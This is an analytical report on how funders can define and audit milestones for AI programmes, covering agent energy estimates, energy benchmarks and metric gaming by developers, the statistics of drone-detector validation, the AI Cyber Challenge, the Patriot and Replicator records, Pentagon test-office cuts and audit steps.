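The evidence on agents is very thin. All of the database's agent figures come from two people's records of their own coding work, and the 150 Wh comes from one of them, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. Hausfather multiplied the number of tokens in his logs by estimates of the energy per token, without metering any energy use himself. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and providers save energy by storing part of that computation. No provider publishes how much energy the rereading still takes, so Hausfather tried values from 1 to 25 per cent of the energy for new text. This unknown accounts for most of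 the range from 60 to 290 Wh. For a whole coding session, the database has estimates of 41 and 600 Wh.

Later work has not closed the gap. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (November 2026) tested three commercial models on 50 software repairs, but it also used assumed values for energy per token. These ranged from 0.48 milliwatt-hours for GPT-4.1-mini to 6.68 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Researchers who metered small agents on their own machines found much lower energy use. In *AgentStop* (2026), a failed attempt at a software repair used about 3 Wh. In *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that typical attempts at coding and data tasks used 2,000 to 7,000 J, or about 0.6 to 1.9 Wh. These results do not refute the 150 Wh figure, since the models were far smaller and many of the tasks were shorter. But no provider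 has published measurements for its most capable agents, so a funder should do its own metering to set a baseline rather than assume 150 Wh.

### Two ways to test a model

A funder that wants to compare models under controlled conditions can choose between two established tests. The AI Energy Score runs every model on the same type of chip, the H100, with one request at a time, and counts only the energy the AI chips use. Its leaderboard shows each model's watt-hours for 1,000 queries and its star rating within its class.

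*The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) tries to imitate a busy service. It sends all the test requests at once and waits until the server is handling as many together as its settings allow. It counts energy and tokens only during this steady state, leaving out the periods when the queue is filling or emptying, and then calculates:

energy per request = (energy in steady state / tokens in steady state) × average output tokens per request

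ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) announced a new version in February, with reasoning tasks, more recent models and Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Like the AI Energy Score, the new version focuses on the energy used by AI chips.

Such differences in method can change the result about sixfold. Elsworth and colleagues found that two existing methods gave about 1.7 and 0.28 Wh per prompt (580 and 3,600 prompts per kWh) for the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

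Handling one request at a time makes models easy to compare, but it wastes much of the chip's capacity. If a developer saved electricity by batching requests better, its AI Energy Score would not improve. Its ML.ENERGY result would improve, but a service that reached full batches for only an hour a day would also score well. ML.ENERGY's approach is closer to what the example programme's managers need, provided that they add the energy used during quiet hours and by the rest of the data centre.

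### How a developer could game the draft milestone

The developer could earn the tranche in a day by switching to a weaker model. Replacing a reasoning answer with a short chat answer cuts energy 14-fold, according to Bahi's figures. The developer could also have the system refuse difficult requests, which would count as inferences that use very little energy.

A developer could lower its reported energy per inference by changing the test conditions rather than the model. Entrants to supercomputer energy rankings have been able to do the same. Suppose the developer measured the whole data centre at the start and only the AI chips at the end. Based on Google's breakdown, this would lower the figure 1.7-fold. If the developer also ran the final test in batches of 16 when its everyday service used batches of 4, the modelled results for GPT-4o suggest a further 3.2-fold fall. Together, these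 changes would reduce the reported figure about 5.5-fold without changing the service users receive.

#### The weakness of a median

The choice of statistic leaves an even easier option. Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models by that average, and finds the one that serves the middle prompt. It reports that model's average as the median for the whole service, rather than taking the median over individual prompts.

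Suppose a service has only two models, a small one that uses 0.1 Wh per prompt and a large one that uses 1 Wh. If the small model answers 49 of every 100 prompts, the middle prompt goes to the large model and the reported median is 1 Wh. If the service reroutes two prompts so that the small model answers 51, the median drops to 0.1 Wh and the developer meets the draft milestone. The total energy for the 100 prompts falls by only 3 per cent, from 55.9 to 54.1 Wh.

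This weakness in the arithmetic is not meant to explain Google's reduction, which Elsworth and colleagues attribute mainly to better models. They had a sound reason to prefer a median. A small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, because they are very long or go to models with few users, and these outliers vary a great deal over time. A mean would therefore have described a typical user's prompt poorly. But the mean is better for a funder that pays to reduce electricity use, because multiplying it by the number of prompts gives the total energy.

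### Energy per successful task

Switching to a mean still leaves the developer free to lower quality. The best protection is to charge the energy of failures to the successes:

energy per successful task = energy of all attempts, including failures / number of successful tasks

Suppose a short chat answer solves a certain kind of hard problem 5 per cent of the time, and a reasoning answer solves it 90 per cent of the time. These success rates are invented, but the energy figures below are Bahi's. On 100 problems, the chat model uses 34 Wh and solves 5, or 6.8 Wh per success. The reasoning model uses 470 Wh and solves 90, or 5.2 Wh per success. The chat model therefore looks about 14 times better on energy per answer, although it uses more energy for each problem it solves.

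This ratio can be calculated without assuming anything about retries. But 6.8 Wh is the expected energy for getting one correct answer from the chat model only if someone keeps asking until it succeeds, which would take 20 attempts on average. Each attempt must also use the same energy and have the same 5 per cent chance of success, regardless of earlier results, and there must be a way to recognise wrong answers that uses little energy.

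Real systems often break these assumptions. A model that fails a problem because it lacks the knowledge will probably fail it again. Panigrahy and colleagues note that an agent usually can't tell when its answer is wrong, so it may stop. In their experiments, the agent retried after technical failures such as timeouts but never after a wrong answer. They therefore counted the attempts each task actually took, and a contract should do the same.

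#### What the measure changes in practice

Panigrahy and colleagues tested their measure on 11,621 tasks with eight models. In 6 of 14 comparisons, the model that used the least energy per task did not use the least per successful task. The very small TinyLlama often used the least energy but gave wrong answers. On a set of tool-using conversations, the Granite model finished every task but passed none of the benchmark's checks, so its energy per success was undefined.

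They also compared running an agent with making a single call to the same model. Where both approaches succeeded at least ten times, the agent used between 1.8 and 51 times as much energy per success, because the single call was good enough. On an exact calculation, which the models usually got wrong by themselves, the agent used a calculator and needed far less energy per success. A funder that looked only at energy per call would have missed both results.

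A change that makes tokens cheaper can also make finished work more expensive. Abkin and colleagues ran two models on 29 tasks, storing the parameters mostly in 4 bits and then in 8. The 4-bit versions used 6 to 16 per cent less energy per token on average. In one task, which asked for sales totals by type of customer, the 4-bit version used 14 per cent less energy per token but needed 59 per cent more tokens. After a small saving on energy outside the model calls, the energy per completed task was 29 per cent higher:

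0.86 × 1.59 × 0.94 ≈ 1.29

In the worst case it was 3.5 times as high, but only three tasks in each of the three main experiments showed a reversal larger than the normal variation between runs.

Energy use depends on the supplier as well as the model. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) compared 19 commercial services that ran the same open model, gpt-oss-120B, and estimated that the energy per correct answer differed by a factor of 6.2. The exact factor is uncertain because they had no access to the data centres and calculated the energy from chips' power ratings and speeds.

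Energy per successful task can favour a model that is usually wrong. If the chat model in the invented example solved 10 per cent of the problems instead of 5, it would use 3.4 Wh per success, less than the reasoning model, while still getting nine answers in ten wrong. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports a milder version of this in real tests. Allowing models up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning gave the highest accuracy in every case, but a lower limit always gave more correct answers per joule. The milestone therefore also needs a minimum success rate, so that a developer cannot meet it with efficient translations that are mostly wrong.

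### Joules per token

Several groups have proposed a simpler standard, the energy used to produce one token. Uptime Institute (2026), a data-centre research company, says joules per token give operators a common unit for comparing models and chips, and convert easily into cost and carbon emissions. Wilhelm and colleagues suggested the measure in 2025 as a complement to accuracy.

*Position* makes the most developed case. It treats a data centre as a factory that turns electricity into tokens, with its output limited by computing speed or by power, whichever runs out first:

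tokens per second = min(computing speed / FLOP per token, power for computers / energy per token) × share of capacity in use

For example, a site with a 12-megawatt supply and a PUE of 1.2 can deliver 10 megawatts to its computers. If each token takes 2 J, the site can generate at most 5 million tokens a second. Halving the energy per token would double that limit without a new grid connection, which can take years to obtain.

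A developer can lower joules per token by having the model produce more tokens. Reading a given prompt takes the same energy however long the answer is, so a longer answer spreads that energy over more tokens. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) points out that a request can therefore use more energy in total while its energy per token falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading a prompt takes 100 J and each output token takes 1 J. An answer of 100 tokens uses 200 J, or 2 J per token. If the same answer is padded to 400 tokens, it uses 500 J, but only 1.25 J per token.

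People also count tokens differently. Wilhelm and colleagues divided energy by input and output tokens together, whereas many benchmarks count only output tokens. Uptime Institute's *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026) stresses that the same hardware gives very different results depending on how busy it is. Published benchmarks tend to show heavily used, highly tuned systems, while a company's own servers may stand idle for much of the day.

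*Position* acknowledges that tokens differ and proposes comparing joules per token only at a fixed quality and speed of service, with the workload, batching, hardware and measurement boundary disclosed. This would be a large improvement on current practice. In *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 studies of ways to save energy and found that they were inconsistent in how they evaluated the trade-offs with speed and accuracy. A funder therefore can't assume that a published saving was achieved without reducing quality.

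With those conditions, joules per token works well for comparing chips or serving software that run the same model on the same prompts, because the number of tokens hardly changes. It suits the example programme less well because the developer may switch to a model that needs more or fewer tokens for the same answers.

### A new draft of the milestone

The managers of the example programme could replace their one-line milestone with this:

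> In month 24, the developer's system correctly completes at least 90 per cent of 1,000 unseen government office tasks and uses no more than half as much energy per correct task as a reference system tested in the same week.

The terms would have to count the energy used by the AI chips, the rest of the servers, reserve machines, cooling and power conversion. The total would include every attempt, supporting model and tool. Tasks would arrive in the pattern of an ordinary day, including quiet hours, and both systems would have to answer within the same time limit. The reported figure would be the total energy divided by the number of tasks completed correctly, not a median.

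The reference system would be the most efficient open-weight model that also gets 90 per cent of the tasks right, running on the same chips. Somebody other than the developer should tune it, because a badly tuned reference would make the target easy. The developer can't meet a target of half the reference system's energy just by waiting for the technology to improve, though the target sounds less impressive than a tenfold cut. The factor of two is a placeholder, and the managers should set the final figure after a pilot test.

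The developer must also not send difficult tasks to another company's model over the internet unless that company supplies metered energy figures. When Panigrahy and colleagues used a remote model, they could measure only the energy used by the computer that sent the requests. An auditor would still need to check the meters, but would at least know which machines the meters had to cover.

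## Testing whether a defence capability works

The third draft milestone of the invented example programme is to deliver a validated drone-detection system for defending bases. The managers have not defined "validated", so the developer could claim the tranche of funding after one successful afternoon of tests at a quiet airfield, and the funder would have few grounds for refusing.

### What "validated" requires

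The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), a directive on dependable AI, separates verification from validation. Verification shows that an AI system meets its written requirements, while validation shows that it meets the user's needs. For example, a detector could pass verification by recognising every drone in a three-year-old specification, but fail validation because the base using it now faces different drones.

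The contract has to start from a mission, such as warning a base's guards early enough for them to act. The threat is an agreed list of drone types, and the conditions include night, bad weather, birds and friendly aircraft. Success is measured against the mission, so an alarm that sounds too late for the guards to respond counts as a miss, even if the software identified the drone correctly. The contract must also name a tester who gains nothing from a pass, and fix the pass mark before anyone sees a result, because people can easily persuade themselves that 85 per cent was always enough once a detector has scored 88.

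A score also needs a baseline. Where AI supports or replaces an existing approach, JSP 936 requires the project to consider the current performance targets, and suggests that it may be appropriate to show that the new system is at least equivalent overall. If guards using their present radar already detect 97 per cent of drones, a new system that detects 95 per cent is worse unless it has another advantage, such as fewer false alarms.

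The fairest way to compare two detectors is to run both on the same flights. Suppose that in 93 flights the new detector misses one drone that the old one catches, and the old detector misses ten that the new one catches. If the two were equally good, each of those 11 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either detector. The probability that ten or more would favour the new one would then be only 12/2,048, or 0.6 per cent.

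Matching the guards' performance is a stronger argument for buying a system than for calling it safe. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) rejects average human performance as a safety threshold for military AI, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. A detector could match the guards' average and still have a blind spot that no guard would have. The funder can use the comparison to judge whether the system is worth buying, but should set safety requirements separately.

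### Demonstrations, developer tests and operational tests

A demonstration shows that a system can work. The developer usually picks the time and the conditions, so the audience rarely sees a failure. The Genesis Mission's pre-recorded video was an extreme case. Demonstrations are useful early in a programme, when people doubt that an idea can work at all, but they provide almost no evidence of how often the system works.

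Developers test their own systems to measure performance and find faults to repair, which the Pentagon calls developmental testing. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends using the results to shape both the system's design and the plans for its use. It also lists calibrated trust among the things to test, meaning that operators rely on the system about as much as they should. A second guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025), on autonomous systems, adds continuous and adversarial testing and presents this work as preparation for operational testing. These tests can be rigorous, but the developer has an interest in the result.

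In an operational test, the intended users operate the system under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to do this for AI. It divides the data into four sets. Developers use one to train the model and another to tune it, and share the third with the testers. The testers keep the fourth to themselves, and it must share no examples with the other three and include situations unlike those in the training data. The testers must also examine the operators and the software together, including whether operators can predict what the system will do and notice when it behaves unexpectedly.

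JSP 936 similarly requires a separate team to verify the model with its own data, which the team should collect separately from the training data where possible. Splitting one set of recordings into training and test data is a weaker check because both halves share the same background. A model that has learned what one airfield looks like on a sunny day may do well on the test half and badly at another base.

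The American manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It would cover a detector trained on labelled drone images, but not a language model that summarised the detector's alarms for a commander.

### How many trials are enough

Neither the manual nor JSP 936 sets a general pass mark. JSP 936 calls for a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure, and it is up to the project to work out how many trials that requires.

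Suppose the detector's true detection rate is p and the trial flights are independent of one another. The chance that it detects all of n drones is then pⁿ. The funder wants to avoid paying for a detector whose true rate is below 95 per cent. Such a detector can still pass by luck, with a probability of less than 0.95ⁿ. To have 95 per cent confidence, the funder needs to keep that probability to 5 per cent or less:

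0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The detector must therefore succeed in all 59 trials. The 95 per cent confidence means that the test would pass an inadequate detector at most one time in 20, not that a detector that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being adequate.

A perfect score in a short test is limited evidence that a detector is reliable. If a detector catches 20 drones out of 20, the lower 95 per cent confidence bound on its detection rate, p, is about 86 per cent (from p²⁰ = 0.05), so it could still miss almost one drone in seven. Higher targets need many more trials. Showing a detection rate of at least 90 per cent with the same confidence takes 29 successes in a row, and showing 99 per cent takes 299.

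A test that requires a perfect score will often fail a good detector. A detector with a true detection rate of 99 per cent, far better than the contract requires, would fail the 59-trial test nearly half the time. A longer test that allows some misses gives the funder the same protection and is fairer to the developer, because a good detector is more likely to pass.

| Trials | Misses allowed | Chance that a 95% detector passes | Chance that a 99% detector passes |
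|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 87% |
| 181 | 4 | 4.9% | 96% |

The funder and the developer have to choose a row of the table before the test. Suppose they plan 59 trials, the detector misses one drone, and the developer asks to continue to 93 trials, where the table allows one miss. Allowing the extension gives a detector with a true detection rate of 95 per cent a second way to pass and raises its chance of passing from 4.8 to 7.5 per cent. Unlimited retakes would raise the chance further. In ten attempts at the 59-trial test, the same detector would have a 39 per cent chance of passing at least once.

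The calculation also fails if the trials are too alike. If one drone flies the same path 59 times in one afternoon, the flights share the same light, weather and background, so they provide little evidence about performance on other days. Varying the conditions helps, but the result is then an average across them. Suppose the detector catches 45 out of 45 drones by day and 14 out of 14 at night. The night flights alone support a detection rate of only about 81 per cent. To show a rate of 95 per cent in each of four conditions, the testers would need at least 236 flights.

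### False alarms

A drone detector's detection rate, which engineers call recall, needs a second measure because a detector that sounds continuously will catch every drone. The second measure is usually precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

Precision depends on how rare the threat is. Suppose one hostile drone a month approaches a base, and the detector catches 95 per cent of them but also gives one false alarm a day. In a 30-day month the guards would hear about 31 alarms, and precision would average about 3 per cent. They would soon learn to ignore the alarm, and a test that measured only detection would not reveal this problem.

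For a contract, a limit on false alarms per week is easier to test than precision, because it doesn't require a guess about how often drones will come. If false alarms occur at random at an average rate of one a week, the chance of having none in t weeks is e^(−t), which falls to 5 per cent after three weeks. Three weeks without a false alarm would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below one a week. Allowing one false alarm extends the test to about five weeks.

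The testers should count false alarms at a working base, since an empty test range has few birds or friendly aircraft to mistake for drones. They also need to keep the detector at the same sensitivity for the detection trials and the false-alarm count. Otherwise, the developer could raise the sensitivity for the trials and lower it for the count, and pass both even though a base can use only one setting at a time.

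### Adversaries and updates

Opponents who learn that a base has a new detector will look for ways around it. The DoD manual requires realistic survivability and lethality tests to include attempts to deceive the model or corrupt its data. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British defence laboratory Dstl, rightly suggests that testers who find no negative evidence probably haven't looked hard enough.

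A fixed set of flights can't represent an opponent who adapts, so the funder can add a red team, a group that plays the opponent, sees the result of each flight and changes its approach within agreed safety limits. Its flights need a separate score. If the system detects 29 out of 29, the funder has good evidence that this red team couldn't keep the detection rate at or below 90 per cent, though a better red team might.

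The developer will also change the system. Retraining a model can improve it on new drones while making it worse on old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. JSP 936 therefore requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after an update. Repeating 93 flights for every update would be impractical if the developer released one each month. Testers could instead replay withheld recordings from earlier trials, fly a smaller sample, and repeat the whole test only after a major change. They would have to refresh the recordings, because a developer that repeatedly sees its scores on the same ones can tune the model to them. According to the manual, the independent data should grow over time.

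### The third milestone redrafted

The managers of the example programme could now write:

> By month 24, an independent team shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that base personnel using the system receive timely warning of at least 95 per cent of drones on the agreed list and no more than one false alarm a week.

The terms would allow at most one miss in 93 flights, flown at times unknown to the operators and spread over day, night and poor weather. With the same settings, the system could raise no more than one false alarm in five weeks at a working base. The existing system would run alongside the new one, which would have to do at least as well. A red team would fly a further 29 times. The base's commander would define "timely" in seconds before the first flight. The result would apply only to the version tested.

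These numbers are placeholders, and a base facing a more serious threat might need 99 per cent. But setting numbers lets both sides tell what would count as failure.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge came closer to this standard than most public tests of defence AI. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 with the health research agency ARPA-H. Teams built systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*, using the organisers' database and the finalists' code.

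Seven of the 42 semifinal teams reached the final, where they ran their systems for about 143 hours in August 2025. Each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers had planted flaws in real open-source programs. They modelled most of these on old flaws but wrote them afresh so that no AI model could have seen them in training. The final had 63 scored flaws.

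Nobody knows how many flaws an ordinary program contains, so nobody can calculate what share of them a system has missed. The organisers knew which flaws had been planted, so they could calculate what share of those a system missed.

The scoring rule favoured work that helps software maintainers. A team earned up to 2 points for an input that proved a flaw existed, up to 6 for a repair that kept the program working, and up to 1 for correctly judging someone else's report of a flaw. These three awards lost up to half their value as time passed. Linking the findings correctly could add up to 7 points, but a wrong link lost points. The penalty for inaccuracy was mild. A team with only half its submissions correct lost 6 per cent of its score, though maintainers who had to read those submissions might have considered the harm greater.

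#### The results

The teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. DARPA gives these results as 86 per cent found and 68 per cent repaired. It describes the second figure as a share of the flaws identified, but 68 per cent is the share of all 63, and the teams repaired 80 per cent of the 54 they found. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 flaws instead, which lowers the figures to 77 and 61 per cent. The extra seven may come from five software projects that the organisers left unscored. If a contract had promised payment for "80 per cent of flaws found", the supplier could have cited the official 86 per cent and the buyer the official 77 per cent.

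All these percentages combine the results of seven systems, but a buyer would normally get only one. They also don't show how much the new technology added. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see which ones make it fail. Under ideal laboratory conditions, it found 34 of the 63 flaws.

Reliability largely decided the ranking. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits, and built much of its lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three. A short demonstration would not have revealed this, because several systems that later stopped had performed well at the start.

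DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. In its slides, a successful task could be a proof, a repair, a judgement or a set of linked findings, so one flaw could count several times. The teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws found. That overstates what a single system would cost, because the seven teams often found the same flaws, but it is closer to what a buyer would want to know. Neither figure includes the cost of two years of development.

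The competition was an independent test but only partly an operational one, because the systems worked alone and no opponent reacted to them. During the final, the teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 repairs. DARPA then offered $1.4 million in bonuses to finalists that used their systems on important software, and tracked how they worked with its maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time the scheme ended in March. These finds show that the systems are useful, but the share of flaws they miss can't be calculated because the total number is unknown.

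### The Patriot missile in the 1991 Gulf War

Combat is the most realistic test available, but it may produce very poor data. In February 1991, President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Patriot missile factory that the air-defence missile had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scud missiles it had engaged, or 98 per cent. After the war, the US Army claimed success in over 80 per cent of engagements in Saudi Arabia and over 50 per cent in Israel. In April 1992 it lowered these figures to over 70 and over 40 per cent.

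Part of the disagreement was over what counted as success. An Army general told Congress that "intercepted" had meant that a Patriot and a Scud crossed paths in the sky. By that measure, a Patriot could succeed even if the Scud's warhead continued to its target.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the evidence in September 1992. In about 9 per cent of engagements, it found the strongest kind of evidence that the warhead had been destroyed or disabled, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud or radar data showing debris after the Patriot exploded. The Army was highly confident of success in about 25 per cent of engagements, but in those without such evidence, the data showed only that the Patriot had come close.

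The 9 per cent is the share of engagements with strong proof of success, though people sometimes misquote it as Patriot's success rate. The true rate could have been higher. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT who studied television footage of the engagements, argued that it could also have been lower. GAO concluded that the data were not good enough to determine how well Patriot had performed. American commanders had chosen not to use data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

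Another 1992 GAO report shows why a test has to match how people will use a system. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, and a tiny error in its timekeeping had grown with every hour. The designers had expected crews to move the system often and run it for only a few hours at a time. Israeli users had reported the problem two weeks earlier, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. The drone detector would run continuously, so the five-week count of false alarms would also test its endurance.

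### Replicator and the counting of units

The target for Replicator, a Pentagon initiative announced in August 2023, was a number of machines. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, by August 2025 at the latest. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that hundreds had arrived rather than thousands. According to its sources, some systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to make in the numbers required.

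The target's strengths were that it had a date, an auditor could check it by counting, and everyone could see that the Pentagon had missed it. Replicator was also meant partly to fix slow production, so counting deliveries was a reasonable way to measure that part.

But even if every machine had arrived on time, the count would have been a poor measure of what a military unit could do with them. A unit also needs trained crews, maintenance, communications that work under pressure, and software to coordinate different types of machine. Thousands of drones in a warehouse would have met the target, though a few hundred with a practised unit might have been more useful. A funder can sensibly pay for deliveries as a step towards a capability if it then tests the whole unit on a mission.

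In 2024, the Pentagon gave Replicator a second aim of protecting important sites from small drones. This time the goal was a meaningful improvement in protection within 24 months of Congress approving the money. That is closer to what a base commander wants, but an auditor couldn't check it without a definition of "meaningful" and a measurement of how well the sites were protected before.

### The Arondite contract

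Arondite, a British defence technology company, won one of the first two contracts in the Sovereign AI scheme, worth £3.1 million. Its project extends Cobalt, software that the Royal Navy and other British forces already use to coordinate missions. The aim is to let the armed forces swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems.

The Cabinet Office announcement says little about testing beyond that companies in the scheme test their technology in real-world settings, and that the new AI will work "even in the toughest frontline conditions". It doesn't name a tester, a mission or a pass mark for Arondite, whereas Doubleword's target included a number. Arondite's contract may specify all three, but the public can't tell from the announcement what the company has to prove.

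The ability to swap models would be fairly easy to test. A military unit could replace one model with another, time the swap, and check that the system still completed the same tasks. Approving each combination of model and task is much harder, because every swap is in effect a model update. Five models and four tasks would make 20 combinations, and showing 95 per cent reliability for each would take at least 1,180 trials in total. The forces would probably have to rely on automated tests for most combinations and save live trials for the riskiest.

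### The Pentagon's operational test office

An independent tester needs enough staff to do the work. In the United States, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the operational testing of major weapons. The military services' own test agencies run the tests, while DOT&E reviews their plans and submits reports to the defence secretary and Congress. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* requires the President to appoint a civilian director, with the Senate's consent, based solely on fitness for the job. A letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) recounts that Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poor testing, including failures of the M16 rifle in Vietnam.

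In May 2025, defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office and estimated that they would save $300 million a year. He described the functions to be removed as redundant and not required by law. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order reduced the civilian staff to 30. The number had risen to 45 by January 2026, the latest count in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

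The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. The cuts do not explain all of the fall, since some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. But staff told GAO that they now had more programmes each, some in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. One of the two directorates the office closed had handled emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, though it did not identify a case of this.

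The office's legal role has not changed, but its approach is changing. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for greatly reducing, or even eliminating, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. Sharing data across these tests can save many flights and reveal faults while they are still cheap to fix. But more of the evidence may then come from people with an interest in the outcome, and the independent office now has fewer staff to examine it. A funder that plans to use a government tester should reserve the people and the test range when it signs the contract, because they may not be available in month 24.

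### Secrecy and the cost of trials

Defence testers can't publish everything, because a list of the conditions in which a detector fails would help adversaries defeat it. In the summer of 2026, DOT&E removed its unclassified annual reports from public view, including some that had been online for years. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Defense News, 2026) reports an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. Critics saw the removal as an attempt to avoid scrutiny, and the lawmakers pointed out in their letter that the law requires an unclassified version of the annual report.

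The official's concern is reasonable for future reports, since AI makes it easier to piece together scattered facts. It is a weaker reason to withdraw old reports, which any serious adversary could have saved long ago. POGO, a watchdog group, has put copies back online. For the drone detector, the funder could publish the pass mark, the number of flights and the tester's name, while keeping secret the list of drones and the circumstances of each miss.

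Live trials are also expensive. At a hypothetical £5,000 each, the 122 flights in the redrafted milestone would cost £610,000, almost a fifth of the value of Arondite's contract. Testers can reduce the number of flights by varying several conditions at once in a planned pattern. DOT&E recommends this method, which is called design of experiments.

Simulation can stretch the budget further. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) describes the British government's investment in Agon, a company building a "virtual battlefield" in which developers can train and test defence AI. A simulator can run thousands of flights overnight, including some that would be too dangerous to fly. But if it draws rain or birds wrongly, every flight shares the error. DOT&E therefore wants testers to keep checking simulations against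 physical trials. For the example programme, simulation could help testers choose the 93 flights, but it should not replace those flights.

### Fielding early and learning in use

Some officials would rather give troops a new system sooner and improve it while it is in use. Hegseth argued for this in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Drones change quickly, so a detector that spends two years in testing may be outdated when it arrives. A base with no detector might also be better off with an imperfect one, and users find faults that test planners did not anticipate, as the Israeli Patriot crews did.

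The promised learning may never happen. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services could use the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast route for new weapons, to avoid operational tests. In February 2026, only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on that route were on DOT&E's oversight list. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that lowering safety thresholds to adopt AI faster could weaken national security, because adversaries could exploit flaws that proper assurance would have caught.

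A detector is also hard to evaluate in use. Guards notice every false alarm, but a drone the detector misses may leave no trace. After a year without incident, guards at the base wouldn't know whether the detector had worked or no drones had come.

Early use makes most sense when a failure leaves people no worse off than before. The example programme could install the detector at one base alongside the existing guards and radar, and forbid the commander to reduce either until the detector has passed its test. The testers could then send unannounced drones at random times and record every result. At two flights a week, they would complete all 93 flights in under 11 months, provided the developer didn't change the model in the meantime.

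## What an outside auditor can verify

Testers of a drone detector can watch every flight, but an auditor of training cost or energy has to work out what happened afterwards, mostly from evidence that belongs to the developer. A training run takes weeks or months inside a locked data centre, and only the model and the records remain when the developer claims its tranche of funding.

### The steps of an audit

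The same eight steps suit all three milestones of the invented example programme.

1. Agree definitions. The funder, the developer and the auditor settle in advance what counts as an operation, a cost, a machine or a successful task.
2. Preserve records. From the first day, the developer keeps its logs, invoices, meter readings and saved copies of the model. It sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from the contents, which exposes any later edit.
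3. Test the instruments. The auditor compares the power meters with a reference meter, and runs a job of known size to see whether the logs record it correctly.
4. Sample the data. The auditor picks records at random. If one record in 20 is false, 59 picks have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, by the same arithmetic as the drone flights.
5. Repeat part of the work, such as a short stretch of training or a few hundred of the test tasks.
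6. Compare independent sources. The developer's logs, the cloud company's bill and the electricity supplier's meter should agree.
7. State the error. If the pass mark is $1.65 per 10¹⁸ FLOP and the auditor finds $1.60, give or take 10 cents, the audit has not shown that the developer passed.
8. Give an opinion: the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or is too weak to decide.

An auditor can't check records that were never kept, as GAO found when it reviewed the Patriot missile. When records do exist, a matching fingerprint shows only that a file hasn't changed since the fingerprint was taken. The original entries may have been false, so the auditor also has to repeat some of the work.

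An auditor can check part of a training run by choosing two consecutive saved copies of the model and retraining from the earlier one with the stated data and code to see whether this produces the later one. Repeating a thousandth of a run of 70 million chip-hours would take 70,000 chip-hours, or $140,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The match may not be exact, because chips round their results and may add them up in a different order each time. OPEN-1B avoids this problem by using integers, but for most large models the auditor would have to decide beforehand how large a difference to accept.

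### Evidence for each metric

| Metric | Evidence | What it proves | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost per FLOP | Invoices | What the developer paid, and to whom | They may leave out free chips from a parent company |
| | Job logs | Which chips ran which job, and for how long | The developer writes them and chooses the labels |
| | Chip inventory | The developer had enough chips for the run | The chips may have been idle or busy with other work |
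| | Training code and saved models | The model's size and number format | They may come from a different run |
| Energy per task | Calibrated meters | How much electricity passed through a cable | Some machines may draw power from another cable |
| | Request logs | How many tasks arrived, and how often the system retried | Failed attempts may be missing |
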